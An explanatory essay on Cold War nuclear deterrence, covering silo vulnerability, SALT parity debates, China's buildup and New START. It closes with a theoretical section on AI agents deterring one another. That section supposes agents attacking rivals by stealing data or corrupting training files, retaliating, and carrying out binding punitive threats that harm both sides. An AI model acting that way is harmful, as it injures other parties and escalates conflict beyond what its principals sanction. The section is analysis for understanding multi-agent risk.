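Suppose 1,000 warheads attack 1,000 silos, one warhead each. They demolish 300 silo doors, leave another 500 missiles unusable for several days, and miss the remaining 200. By the American measure 700 missiles have survived, but by the Soviet measure only 200 have. For the same attack, k in the earlier force-sizing model, the number of weapons each attacking weapon destroys, would be 0.3 by the American measure and 0.8 by the Soviet one. Two equal sides would then need about 71 weapons each by the American measure and 250 each by the Soviet one.

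Soviet officers assumed that American scientists had run similar tests and reached the same result. By Soviet calculations, one ground burst could typically disable two silos less than two kilometres apart, which is why the closely spaced American silos looked to them like first-strike weapons. (The silos were not the only reason for this belief. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told Hines that Soviet intelligence had learned of American plans to launch at the first signs that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack.)

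Americans made the corresponding mistake. Soviet silos were fairly safe by American measures, so most Americans did not see how worried Soviet planners were. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had cut the time needed to launch a missile from as much as 30 minutes to about one. Many Americans took this as preparation for a first strike, but Hines thinks the main purpose was to launch before American warheads landed. A quick launch would serve either purpose, and the Soviet military apparently never gave up the option of striking first, so the American suspicion had some basis. Hines's account of the tests depends heavily on Tsygichko's memory, and his account of what each side assumed about the other is partly inference.

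### The window of vulnerability

In the late 1970s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy nearly all American ICBMs in their silos. According to one common claim, 210 of the 1,400 Soviet ICBMs could destroy about 90 percent of the American ones. After such an attack, the United States would still have submarines and bombers able to destroy Soviet cities. But the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return, so a president might not dare to retaliate. They expected the danger to last from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived later in the decade, a period known as the "window of vulnerability".

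The claim depended on accuracy, which analysts measure by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, compared American estimates with Soviet records in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. He found the records in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party official who advised on the defence industry.

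| Soviet missiles | Entered service | American estimate of CEP | CEP in Soviet records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 | 1974–75 | about 470 m, later 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions | 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

American estimators lowered the first figure from 470 to 400 metres after a Team B panel challenged it. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the three missiles. The estimators apparently mistook these for a new generation they had expected in the 1980s, and credited them with that generation's accuracy. Soviet leaders did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres until 1983, and those missiles did not enter service until the late 1980s. The improved missiles may have been somewhat less accurate than the table shows, because the test range was shorter than the distance to American silos.

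A difference of 150 metres has a large effect. If misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that a warhead lands more than a distance R from its target is

0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Suppose a warhead destroys any silo within 300 metres. With a CEP of 250 metres, one warhead has a 63 percent chance of doing so, and two have an 86 percent chance. With a CEP of 400 metres, the chances fall to 32 and 54 percent. If the Soviet Union fired two warheads at each of 1,000 American silos and every missile worked, about 140 silos would survive with a CEP of 250 metres and 460 with a CEP of 400 metres.

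Podvig's fuller calculation, based on the warhead yields and missile numbers in the records, found that American intelligence had credited Soviet missiles with an ability to destroy American silos that they did not reach until 1991, a decade later, and then only barely. American analysts also overrated the strength of Soviet silos. They thought the silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch or far more, but the strongest were built for 1,500, and about 40 percent for 150 or less. In 1978 the analysts thought about 650 Soviet ICBMs could survive an American first strike, while Podvig's estimate for 1979 is about 300.

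Podvig also argues that Soviet planners were not seeking a first-strike force. They spent heavily on mobile missiles, early warning and electronics that would work after a nuclear attack. In the late 1970s they considered much more accurate guided warheads but did not deploy them. The decision not to deploy them is the better evidence, since a government planning a first strike would also want early warning and missiles that could survive. His case is somewhat weaker than he presents it, because he also says that better accuracy was a main goal of the improved missiles. In the early 1980s Ustinov asked Dvorkin's institute to study a low-flying missile attack on American silos. The institute found that it would not work and advised against planning for one.

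Even accurate figures would not have shown that Soviet leaders would risk an attack, because those leaders would have had to trust a calculation about a kind of war nobody had fought. American analysts used such calculations constantly, and those who feared the window assumed Soviet leaders would stake their country on them. Danilevich told Hines that if war could be reduced to arithmetic, one side would announce that it had twice as many weapons and ask the other to surrender. He thought a side could outnumber its enemy three to one and still lose.

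### When likeness was the better guess

Assuming that a rival thinks differently can mislead as badly as assuming that it thinks alike, because someone who assumes difference still has to work out how the rival thinks, and may fill the gap with hopes or fears. Garthoff describes a case in which the estimators would have done better to look at American behaviour. Their forecasts of Soviet forces in the 1960s were low partly because they assumed Moscow shared an American theory that a few hundred protected ICBMs would be enough for deterrence. But the United States, which also wanted mainly to deter, had already chosen to build more than 1,000.

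Team B made a similar mistake when it wrote that the Soviet build-up "certainly exceeds any requirement for mutual deterrence". Garthoff answered that the United States, which claimed to want only deterrence, had built even larger forces. Others called the growth of the Soviet force unprecedented, but the United States had added 1,060 missile launchers and bombers in the five years before 1968, slightly more than the 1,050 the Soviet Union added from 1968 to 1972.

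The historian Kyle Balzer defends the critics of mirror-imaging in *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022). He argues that American assessments improved in the 1970s because Schlesinger and others stopped expecting Soviet leaders to follow American logic. Schlesinger's version of this idea fits the later evidence well, because he expected entrenched bureaucracies to shape what the Soviet Union built. But Balzer also cites Danilevich's admission that the Soviet Union had sought superiority as evidence that Moscow rejected American ideas of stability. In Hines's account, Danilevich said the Soviet Union had sought superiority "just as the U.S." did.

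American officials made one deliberate attempt to base deterrence on what Soviet leaders valued. A member of Team B told the broadcaster WGBH that the Carter administration at first rejected the panel's findings. A second panel then reached similar ones, and in 1980 President Carter issued Presidential Directive 59. According to Hines, officials believed that Soviet leaders cared most about their personal power, the Soviet state and their hold on Eastern Europe. American planners therefore aimed missiles at all three, though they put the leaders far down the target list, and officials leaked the gist of the directive so that Moscow would know. Soviet officials saw it as a plan to destroy their leadership in a surprise attack. This reaction was foreseeable without a theory of Soviet culture, because an American president would probably have thought the same if he had learned that Soviet planners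 had singled out his government.

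## Why equal numbers mattered politically

In March 1974 Schlesinger told Congress that even after a more devastating attack than he thought any adversary could deliver, American forces could still kill over 30 percent of the Soviet Union's people and wreck over three-quarters of its industry. That would have satisfied even McNamara's stricter, earlier standard. Schlesinger also said neither country could hope to disarm the other with a first strike. But in the same report, *Strategic Forces* (1974), he called it "impermissible" for the Soviet Union to gain a one-sided ability to destroy American ICBMs. He wanted "essential equivalence" between the two forces, and wanted the Soviet Union and "third audiences" to perceive it.

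A force can meet the assured destruction criterion and still fail Schlesinger's test, which depends on how other people think the two forces compare. American and Soviet leaders cared about that comparison for several reasons, most of which had little to do with retaliation.

### What equality was supposed to buy

Equal numbers mattered partly because they could affect bargaining in a crisis. *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), a paper for the Pentagon, describes a severe crisis in which the Soviet Union had a much larger force than the United States. A Soviet leader could claim to believe that this advantage would limit his losses enough to make war preferable to backing down. Even if he knew this was false, the Americans might be at a marked disadvantage in the negotiations, presumably because they could not be sure he was bluffing.

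Boylan and colleagues also showed how much McGeorge Bundy, an experienced official, had changed his view. In 1964 he wrote that American superiority had always had considerable value for peace. In 1969 he wrote that new strategic weapons would give neither country any serious political opportunity, even if one side gained a much larger lead than anyone then expected. The Soviet force had grown greatly by then, so he may have had good reason to change his mind.

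Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders thought the balance mattered politically. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet deputy premier Anastas Mikoyan reportedly told ambassadors from allied countries that the missiles in Cuba were meant partly to achieve "a definite change in the power relation" between the socialist and capitalist worlds. The wording may not be exact, because Boylan and colleagues took the quotation from Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was quoting an unpublished paper by a former Hungarian ambassador.

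Alliances gave the United States its own reason to care about nuclear numbers. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* points out that it had promised to defend Western Europe and Japan, while the Soviet Union's allies were its near neighbours. Henry Kissinger, who ran American foreign policy for much of the 1970s, explained in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that since 1945 the United States had relied on superior nuclear forces to make up for the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces and its closeness to the places in dispute. By 1973 the Soviet Union had as many intercontinental missiles and bombers as the United States.

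Equality therefore hurt the Americans more than the Soviets. An American president's threat to use nuclear weapons first on behalf of West Germany was more believable when the United States would suffer less damage in the war than its enemy. Parity made this threat less believable, and Kissinger called even equal destructive power a revolution in NATO doctrine. European governments still had some reassurance because they could see that the United States was not behind, but they had less than in 1960.

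Parity also mattered to Soviet leaders as a sign of status. They had been far behind the United States for most of the nuclear age, and Burr and Savranskaya describe them as suffering from a "strategic inferiority complex" in the 1960s and 1970s. A treaty with equal terms would show that the United States accepted them as equals, regardless of the weapons' military value.

### Equality in the SALT talks

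The two governments negotiated over numbers in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. In May 1972 President Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the Interim Agreement essentially froze missile launchers at the number each country had in service or under construction. Each country could add submarine launchers, up to a limit, if it dismantled older launchers.

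Three days later the two leaders signed a declaration of Basic Principles. In the passage that the U.S. Congress (1972) endorsed that September, they recognised each other's security interests "based on the principle of equality" and renounced efforts to gain unilateral advantage. That passage does not contain the phrase "equal security", though people often trace the phrase to the declaration. In June 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev used the phrase "equal security interests" in *Basic Principles of Negotiations on the Further Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1973). A later joint communiqué, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, attributes "equal security" to the 1972 declaration.

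Two countries with equal forces may not be equally secure if one has more enemies or is closer to them. Soviet negotiators used the phrase "equal security" to argue that they deserved compensation for both disadvantages, while Americans tended to read it as a promise of equal numbers.

The Interim Agreement left the Soviet Union with a lead in offensive missile launchers, which an editorial in the Congressional Record (1972) puts at 2,130 to 1,710. Nixon's officials argued that American multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and better technology made up for the gap. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), supporters also compared the limits with what the Soviet Union would probably have built in five years without an agreement, and by that comparison the agreement favored the United States.

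Senator Henry Jackson argued that "technology cannot substitute for numbers" and proposed an amendment urging the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The White House accepted the amendment because, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*, opposing Jackson and losing would have been an even worse humiliation.

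While the White House accepted numerical equality as a goal, the Pentagon planned new warheads that could destroy hardened targets. A spokesman explained that since the agreements ruled out superiority in numbers of missiles, "we are recommending technological superiority." The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked the Soviet lead in ICBMs but supported SALT because Nixon had firmly committed himself to modernising American forces, as the chairman recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979). The limits on launchers thus helped win support for new weapons that the agreement did not limit.

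At a press conference in July 1974, after exhausting talks in Moscow, Kissinger lost patience with his critics. "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" he asked, and he questioned what anyone could do with it "at these levels of numbers." In a 1982 book excerpted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), Keith Payne said the outburst fairly summarized much American thinking. He complained that people on both sides of the debate usually assumed superiority did or didn't matter without giving reasons.

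Kissinger withdrew the remark in 1979, telling the Senate that it had reflected "fatigue and exasperation, not analysis". He said that if the United States dropped out of the arms race, a younger group of Soviet leaders would eventually work out what to do with superiority. He did not say what that might be, which left his original question unanswered. By then he was out of office and détente was unpopular, and Arms Control Wonk judges that he changed his position to suit the political climate.

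In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed to limit each country to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers. In a briefing issued by the White House (1974), Kissinger described their joint statement as the breakthrough negotiators had been seeking. The limit met Jackson's demand for equal numbers of launchers, but NZPA-Reuter reported in December that he was leading the critics, and Kissinger was warning Congress that a divisive debate could endanger détente. The critics now complained mainly about throw-weight.

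### What to count

Throw-weight is the weight a missile can send towards its target, including the warheads and the equipment that releases them. Soviet missiles were generally bigger than American ones. Schlesinger estimated in 1974 that the throw-weight of the Soviet ICBM force could rise from 6 or 7 million pounds to between 10 and 12 million. With multiple warheads on each missile, the ICBMs alone might then carry about 7,000 warheads of one to two megatons each.

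The Soviet Union depended on large land-based missiles for practical reasons. They were cheaper to make, according to Burr and Savranskaya, and Soviet geography made it hard to operate submarines. A limit on throw-weight would have cut mainly the missiles that Soviet planners relied on most. The United States, which had chosen smaller missiles and put many of its warheads at sea, would have given up much less.

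If two rivals each insist on equality in whatever they have less of, they can keep building indefinitely even though neither asks for more than equality. Suppose A has 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, and B has 1,400 missiles with one each. A builds 400 more missiles to match B, which brings it to 4,200 warheads. B has only 1,400 warheads, so if it can put only one on each missile, it needs 4,200 missiles to catch up. A then needs 4,200 missiles too, which gives it 12,600 warheads and puts B behind again.

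B can stop it by putting three warheads on each of its 1,400 missiles, so that both sides have 1,400 missiles and 4,200 warheads. The Soviet Union did something like this in the 1970s. But if B's missiles are larger, they can carry more or bigger warheads, and A is now behind in throw-weight.

The two governments also disagreed about which weapons to include. Early in SALT, Soviet negotiators wanted to call a weapon strategic if it could reach the other country's territory. That would have included American aircraft in Europe and on carriers near the Soviet Union (called forward-based systems), but not Soviet missiles that could reach only Western Europe. The Americans wanted to classify weapons by range. The SALT II treaty of 1979, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an intercontinental missile as one that can fly more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance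 between the north-eastern edge of the continental United States and the north-western edge of the continental Soviet Union.

That definition suited American negotiators. A Soviet general comparing two forces of 2,400 could add to the American side the British, French and Chinese weapons aimed at his country, along with the American aircraft based nearby, and conclude that the Soviet Union was behind. An American general could compare the throw-weight of the same two forces and conclude that the United States was behind, and neither would have made an arithmetic error.

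A better measure would not necessarily have settled the argument. According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II*, supporters of the treaty thought the two forces were essentially equal in power, so small differences between their parts did not matter. Opponents thought the United States was falling behind and considered even apparently marginal differences important. Someone who expected the Soviet Union to exploit a lead had good reason to look for one, and could usually find one because there were so many ways to count.

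### What Moscow said and what it sought

On 18 January 1977, two days before Jimmy Carter became president, Brezhnev gave a speech in Tula. He called it absurd to claim that the Soviet Union was going beyond what defence required and seeking superiority in order to strike first. In the official English text, *Brezhnev Speech* (1977), he says that Soviet policy is to have enough to deter anyone from attacking and to reduce armaments. He also urged the new administration to complete the Vladivostok agreement quickly.

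Some Western analysts thought the speech marked a real change. *Changing soviet doctrine on nuclear war* argues that Brezhnev ended a debate that had lasted more than ten years by denying that damage in a nuclear war could be limited, and that Soviet leaders were afterwards united in presenting mutual assured destruction as a reality.

Former Soviet officials gave Hines a different account of the arsenal. Tsygichko believed that the political leadership set out to gain superiority after reaching parity in the early 1970s, and that the Soviet Union officially adopted parity only after 1985. He is the only source for that date. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the commission on nuclear testing at Semipalatinsk, said the Soviet Union eventually took the lead in launchers, silo protection, warhead power and missile range.

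Brezhnev denied seeking superiority *with the aim of* striking first, and the interviewees' account doesn't contradict him, because they wanted superiority mainly for safety. They thought the balance was stable only when one side was clearly ahead, and they preferred that side to be theirs. Superiority would also have protected Soviet influence in Europe and elsewhere. But Americans could hardly have been expected to find these motives reassuring, and Brezhnev's listeners would have taken his words as a denial that Moscow wanted superiority at all.

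The interviewees based their reasoning on the view that the balance was always changing. If a new missile takes eight years to develop and the rival's force grows by 5 percent a year, a government that plans to match the rival's present force will have only 68 percent of the rival's force when the missiles are ready. To be equal by then, it must plan for 1.48 times the rival's present force. If the rival's intelligence officers discover this plan, they will see a government trying to build a force nearly half again as large as their own country's.

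Carter's senior advisers disagreed about whether Soviet leaders accepted parity. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, believed they did, because more weapons did not necessarily bring more capability and each side's advantages offset the other's. Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought Soviet leaders believed one side was always ahead or moving ahead. The interviews with Soviet officials support Brzezinski's view. Hines concludes that if the United States had curtailed its programmes, the Soviet Union would probably have kept building in the hope of superiority, partly because its defence industry needed the work. That is a guess, since nobody tested it, and the same officials insisted they were afraid of falling behind American technology.

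Hines thinks the Soviet Union had gained some superiority by the early 1980s, but this did not make Soviet leaders feel any safer.

### Did larger numbers buy influence?

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig tested whether nuclear superiority helps a state prevail in a crisis in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He reasoned that each side in a nuclear crisis raises the risk of war until one gives way. A state with more weapons would suffer somewhat less in a war, so its leaders should be willing to run a slightly higher risk. Across the 20 crises he examined between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, the state with the larger arsenal achieved its main aims 54 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the state with the smaller one. The relationship held after he accounted for other influences, such as conventional power and how close the crisis was to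 each state's territory.

Kroenig's data cover only twenty crises. The 52 observations count each of 26 pairs of states twice, once from each side, and several pairs can come from the same crisis, so the 26 pairs are not independent tests. In the early Cold War crises, the United States also had many advantages besides its larger arsenal.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it is to separate the effect of nuclear superiority from that of other factors. The United States had far more nuclear weapons in 1962, and Khrushchev withdrew his missiles. But American conventional forces also dominated the Caribbean, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy would hardly have made those concessions if he had thought his lead in warheads made a war acceptable.

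Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann were more sceptical in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They studied about 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force to make another change its behaviour or give something up. About 20 percent of threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded, compared with about 32 percent of those from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for this purpose because a state can't use them to seize disputed territory without ruining it, and because using them over a modest demand would provoke such a strong international backlash that the threat is hard to believe.

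Governments choose when to threaten, so the lower success rate doesn't show that nuclear weapons make threats weaker. A nuclear-armed state may make harder demands, or its rivals may give way before it has to threaten them. The two studies also measured different things. Kroenig compared rivals that both had nuclear weapons and counted successful defence of the status quo as a win, while Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at demands for change, mostly against states without nuclear weapons. A larger arsenal may help a state stand firm against another nuclear power but do little to help it take anything. That would still be a reason to avoid inferiority, though a weaker one than Jackson's supporters had in mind.

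Jervis thought that superiority mattered little militarily once both sides could retaliate, but that it could still affect a crisis if leaders believed it mattered. A government that thinks it is behind may give way, and a rival that expects this may push harder. The belief then appears correct, even though the extra weapons would not have protected anyone. Boylan and colleagues quote a Chinese official who made a similar point, saying that nuclear weapons increase a country's bargaining power "only if the other country fears them".

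This argument partly supports Schlesinger's concern with perceptions, but it also suggests that American politicians handled the problem badly. If inferiority does harm mainly because people believe in it, a senator who tells the world that his country is inferior adds to the harm. Officials could instead have explained why the difference in launchers did not matter, but they would have had to convince allies and rivals as well as voters. When Nixon's officials tried this in 1972, they failed to convince even the Senate.

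The Soviet Union seems to have gained little politically from its lead. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* argues that even a theoretical ability to destroy American ICBMs probably could not have brought political gains, because the result of an attack was so uncertain and the remaining American forces so formidable. In 1983, when the Soviet Union had more missiles and bombers than the United States, NATO began to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe despite strong Soviet objections. One case can't refute Kroenig's statistics, but someone who believed that superiority matters would have expected the Soviet lead to help in a dispute like this.

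### China and the end of New START

China kept a small nuclear force for decades while the two superpowers had thousands of warheads, but it expanded that force in the 2020s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 350 warheads at the start of 2022 and at least 600 at the start of 2025. In 2021, analysts using commercial satellite photographs found that China was building about 300 missile silos in its northern deserts. The Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

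In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that China was expanding its arsenal because its leaders had come to see a large one as a general symbol of strength. They expected it to make the United States accept China's rise and stop trying to contain it, but did not necessarily have a detailed idea of what the extra warheads would do in a war. This aim is close to the Soviet wish for recognition as an equal, although China could get much of the political effect without matching American numbers.

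Other specialists put more weight on military reasons. Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan, in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), stressed Chinese fears that better American missile defences and precise weapons could leave China unable to retaliate, and that the United States might use nuclear weapons in a limited way during a conventional war. Some American officials and analysts suspect that China's purpose is more aggressive, and that it wants a larger force to discourage the United States from intervening if China attacked Taiwan.

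The silos fit all three explanations. An attacker would need 600 warheads to aim two at each of 300 silos, so even empty silos could help the missiles in the others survive. The silos also look impressive in photographs, and missiles in them would make American leaders think harder about a war over Taiwan. The timing gives Zhao's account some support, since Chinese planners had worried about American missile defences for many years before they built on this scale. But by then China also had more money, and American defences had improved. Very few people know what Xi Jinping and his colleagues said when they made the decision, and analysts who infer a purpose from the size of a force are using a method that worked badly for Team B.

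New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The two countries signed it in 2010, and it allowed each of them 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. At the start of 2025, Russia had about 1,720 deployed strategic warheads and the United States about 1,670, by independent estimates. Both figures were above 1,550, but neither country was necessarily breaking the treaty, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

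By SIPRI's figures, Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its total military stockpile at that time and the United States had about 3,700, roughly six times as many as China. Both larger powers keep warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles and bombers much faster than they could build new ones.

Some Americans now argue that their country needs a larger force because it faces two major nuclear rivals. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that American strategic forces would have to be larger, different in composition, or both. Soviet negotiators made a similar argument in the 1970s for counting British, French and Chinese weapons, but American negotiators rejected it.

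Strict parity can't work among three countries if the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China combined and Russia insists on as many as the United States. No pair of numbers will satisfy both while China has any warheads at all. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States did not need to outnumber its rivals' combined forces to deter them. If American leaders hold to that view, a Chinese buildup need not lead the United States and Russia to add warheads too, as long as enough American weapons would survive an attack by either rival or by both.

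## How AI agents could misjudge what deters each other

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by choosing actions over time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report that groups of agents already do work ranging from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle. They expect agents to interact much more often in future. An agent acting for a state, a firm or itself might then have to deter another agent from attacking it, and would face McNamara's question of how much retaliation is enough. The argument that agents could get the answer wrong is theoretical, because nobody has yet observed AI agents deterring each other over high stakes.

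An AI agent might attack a rival by stealing its data, emptying its account or corrupting the files it learns from. The victim could retaliate by destroying some of the attacker's resources, such as money or computing time, by getting the attacker shut out of a market or network, or by refusing to cooperate with it again. Refusing to cooperate may do the victim little harm, but it hurts only an attacker that would have gained from further dealings.

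### The least loss that deters

Let G be what an attack is worth to the attacker, q the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it, L the size of the loss, and v the weight the attacker gives each unit of loss. The threat of retaliation deters when

q × L × v > G

so L must be greater than G/(q × v). An agent needs no feelings for this to apply. To say that it values something means only that its choices depend on gaining or losing it.

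Suppose the attack is worth 20 to the attacker, who sees an even chance of retaliation. A defender that assumes v is 1 will prepare to inflict a loss of 40 (strictly, slightly more). If the attacker's v is actually 4, a loss of 10 would be enough. If it is 0.25, the defender would need to inflict a loss of 160, so 40 won't stop the attack.

A defender that prepared too little would soon find out, but one that prepared too much might never learn of its mistake. A rival that 10 retaliatory weapons would have deterred is also deterred by 40, which looks like proof that 40 was the right number. The excess can still do harm by enlarging both sides' forces. In the earlier force-sizing model, a fourfold overestimate by one side alone raises the two forces from 100 weapons each to 300 and 200.

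Small errors in judging the attacker multiply. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at 0.25 instead of 0.5 and gives each unit of loss half the weight the defender expected, the defender needs 160. If the attacker also values the prize at 40 instead of 20, the defender needs 320.

The value of attacking also depends on what the attacker expects to happen if it waits. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the defender will then strike first and do it harm worth 60. If attacking now would prevent this, the attack is worth an extra 30, or 50 instead of 20, and the loss needed to deter it rises from 40 to 100. Wohlstetter and Rowen said much the same about a Soviet leader in a crisis. Karl Mueller of RAND applies the idea to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He cites Japan in 1941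 as a state that attacked out of desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders would feel similarly if they were about to lose decisively in the race to build AI that outperforms people at most important tasks.

Reassurance can therefore reduce the amount of retaliation needed to deter an attack. If the attacker's estimate of the chance that the defender will strike first falls from 50 to 10 percent, the attack is worth only 26 to the attacker, and a loss of 52 will deter it.

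### Different world models

An agent's world model is its internal picture of how the world and other agents behave, which it uses to predict consequences. Two agents with different world models can disagree about q, the chance of retaliation. Suppose a defender thinks it has a 90 percent chance of keeping its means of retaliation after an attack, a 90 percent chance of identifying the attacker, and an 80 percent chance of then carrying out its threat. The chance of retaliation is then about 65 percent, so threatening a loss of 31 should deter an attack worth 20. But the attacker acts on its own estimate, even if the defender's is right. If the attacker's world model puts the same three chances at 50, 40 and 50 percent, it expects retaliation only 10 percent of the time, and the defender must threaten a loss of 200 to deter it.

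Identifying the attacker would matter more between AI agents than it did between nuclear powers. Mueller thinks that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but that threats of retaliation may do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less, which would lower G as well as q.

Agents could also measure damage differently, as American and Soviet planners did with silos. One agent might count a data centre as lost after a day offline, while another might count only permanent damage and expect its victim to recover and retaliate.

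Uncertainty can sometimes discourage an attack. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, the political scientist James Fearon suggests that advanced hacking could make states less willing to start military operations, because an enemy might already have broken into the systems they would rely on. He calls this a possible "mild force for peace". If an attack worth 20 has an even chance of working, its expected value is 10, and a loss of 20 deters it. But the defender's retaliation also depends on computers. If the attacker halves its estimate of q as well, the loss needed to deter it goes back up to 40.

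### Different values

Agents may differ even more in what they value. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can easily duplicate AI software. If someone deleted one of an agent's 1,000 interchangeable copies, the agent would lose a thousandth of its capacity and could probably start another copy. A person who threatened to do this might assume that the agent would see it as a person sees death. The same agent might care a lot about losing the computing account that all its copies run on, or a copy with unique memories. This is a guess about future agents, whose values would probably depend on how developers trained them.

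States can make the same mistake about each other's AI projects. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might be glad to trade its rook for its opponent's queen. Suppose the leading state threatens to answer sabotage by sabotaging the other's project. If the trailing state values its own project at 30 and stopping the leader's at 50, the threat won't deter it, even if retaliation is certain.

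An agent that watches a rival's behaviour may still misjudge its values, because the same behaviour can have different motives. Jesse Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021) illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

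Clifton's responder rejects any offer below 20 percent. It may object to unfair treatment or want a reputation that will bring better offers later. Both explanations fit the record equally well, however long it is, but they predict different behavior in a final game. In Clifton's example, a responder that mainly objects to unfairness would reject anything below 15 percent in that game, while one that mainly wants a reputation would accept anything above 5 percent.

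A proposer that is 90 percent sure of the reputation explanation expects to do best by offering just over 5 percent of the money. It expects to keep 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the total, compared with 0.85 from the safer offer of just over 15 percent. If the responder really objects to unfairness, it rejects the low offer and both players get nothing. Clifton admits to choosing 90 percent to produce this outcome, and a proposer that was only 85 percent sure would make the safer offer. But no number of earlier games would have corrected the proposer's belief.

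An agent's past retaliation may not show whether it will retaliate when a relationship is about to end. It may have retaliated only to discourage future attacks, or because its developers trained it to retaliate whatever the consequences. A rival that wrongly assumed the agent cared only about the future might attack at their last meeting and be surprised when it retaliated.

### Different training

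Two agents that run on the same model and have similar instructions could often predict each other fairly well by mirror-imaging, which means working out what they would do in the other's position. This method becomes unreliable when the agents come from different developers, or when the same model serves two employers with different aims. An agent would need to know how similar its rival's training was before it could judge whether its own reactions were a good guide to its rival's.

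Even agents trained for the same purpose can clash. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) considers two teams that separately train agents to be fair. The agents repeatedly play a version of chicken, a game in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do badly if neither gives way. One fair arrangement is to take turns, for average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. Another is to equalise the payoffs at about 0.9 each by letting the second player get its way twelve times for every seven times the first does.

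If each agent learned a different one of these rules and punishes violations of it, each will treat the other as the offender. Neither team would discover this if it tested only its own agents together. Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for still building and testing AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact.

Two agents with similar training may predict each other well but share a mistake about the world, such as overestimating how easily an attack could destroy their means of retaliation. In the force-sizing model, a shared mistake of this kind made both sides build far larger forces than they needed.

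### When agents can't settle the matter by talking

Some disagreements come from private information, facts that only one agent knows. For example, the attacker may know its own v while the defender has to guess it. Disclosing v would solve this if the defender could believe the attacker. But an agent planning an attack wants the defender to prepare too little, so it has a reason to exaggerate how much it would mind a loss. A peaceful agent might say the same thing sincerely, to avoid provoking a build-up, so the defender learns little from the claim unless it can check it.

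Agents can also disagree because they have different priors, which are the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence in question. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior, update correctly on what they learn, and have common knowledge of each other's resulting probabilities, then those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on. The theorem does not cover people or agents who start with different priors.

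Suppose two agents see a test result that is four times as likely if a third agent would retaliate as if it wouldn't. An agent that was 50 percent confident that the third agent would retaliate should now be 80 percent confident, while one that started at 5 percent should rise only to 17 percent. They still disagree, even though they have shared all their evidence and made no error. After three independent results like this one, they would be at about 98 and 77 percent, so more evidence can reduce their disagreement. It can't when every result is equally likely under both hypotheses, as in Clifton's ultimatum game.

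Different priors can cause an agent to carry out a threat that both sides wanted to avoid. In Clifton's 2020 essay, one agent demands resources from another and may have bound itself to punish a refusal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target would lose 30 by giving in and 100 by being punished. It should give in only if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that the threat is real. The threatening agent believes the target puts the chance at 50 percent, so it binds itself and makes the demand. The target actually puts the chance at 20 percent and refuses, and the threatening agent carries out a punishment that harms both.

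If the agents had shared a prior, the threatening one would have foreseen the refusal and not bound itself. One commenter on the essay objected that differing priors are only one way of knowing too little about a partner, and that designers should make agents cope with unfamiliar partners in general. Another replied that agreeing on priors in advance is sometimes easier than building agents that can manage without agreement, but not always. Designers can do both, though agents built by bitter rivals may have to rely mostly on their ability to cope without agreed priors.

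### Deterring a rival's AI project by sabotage

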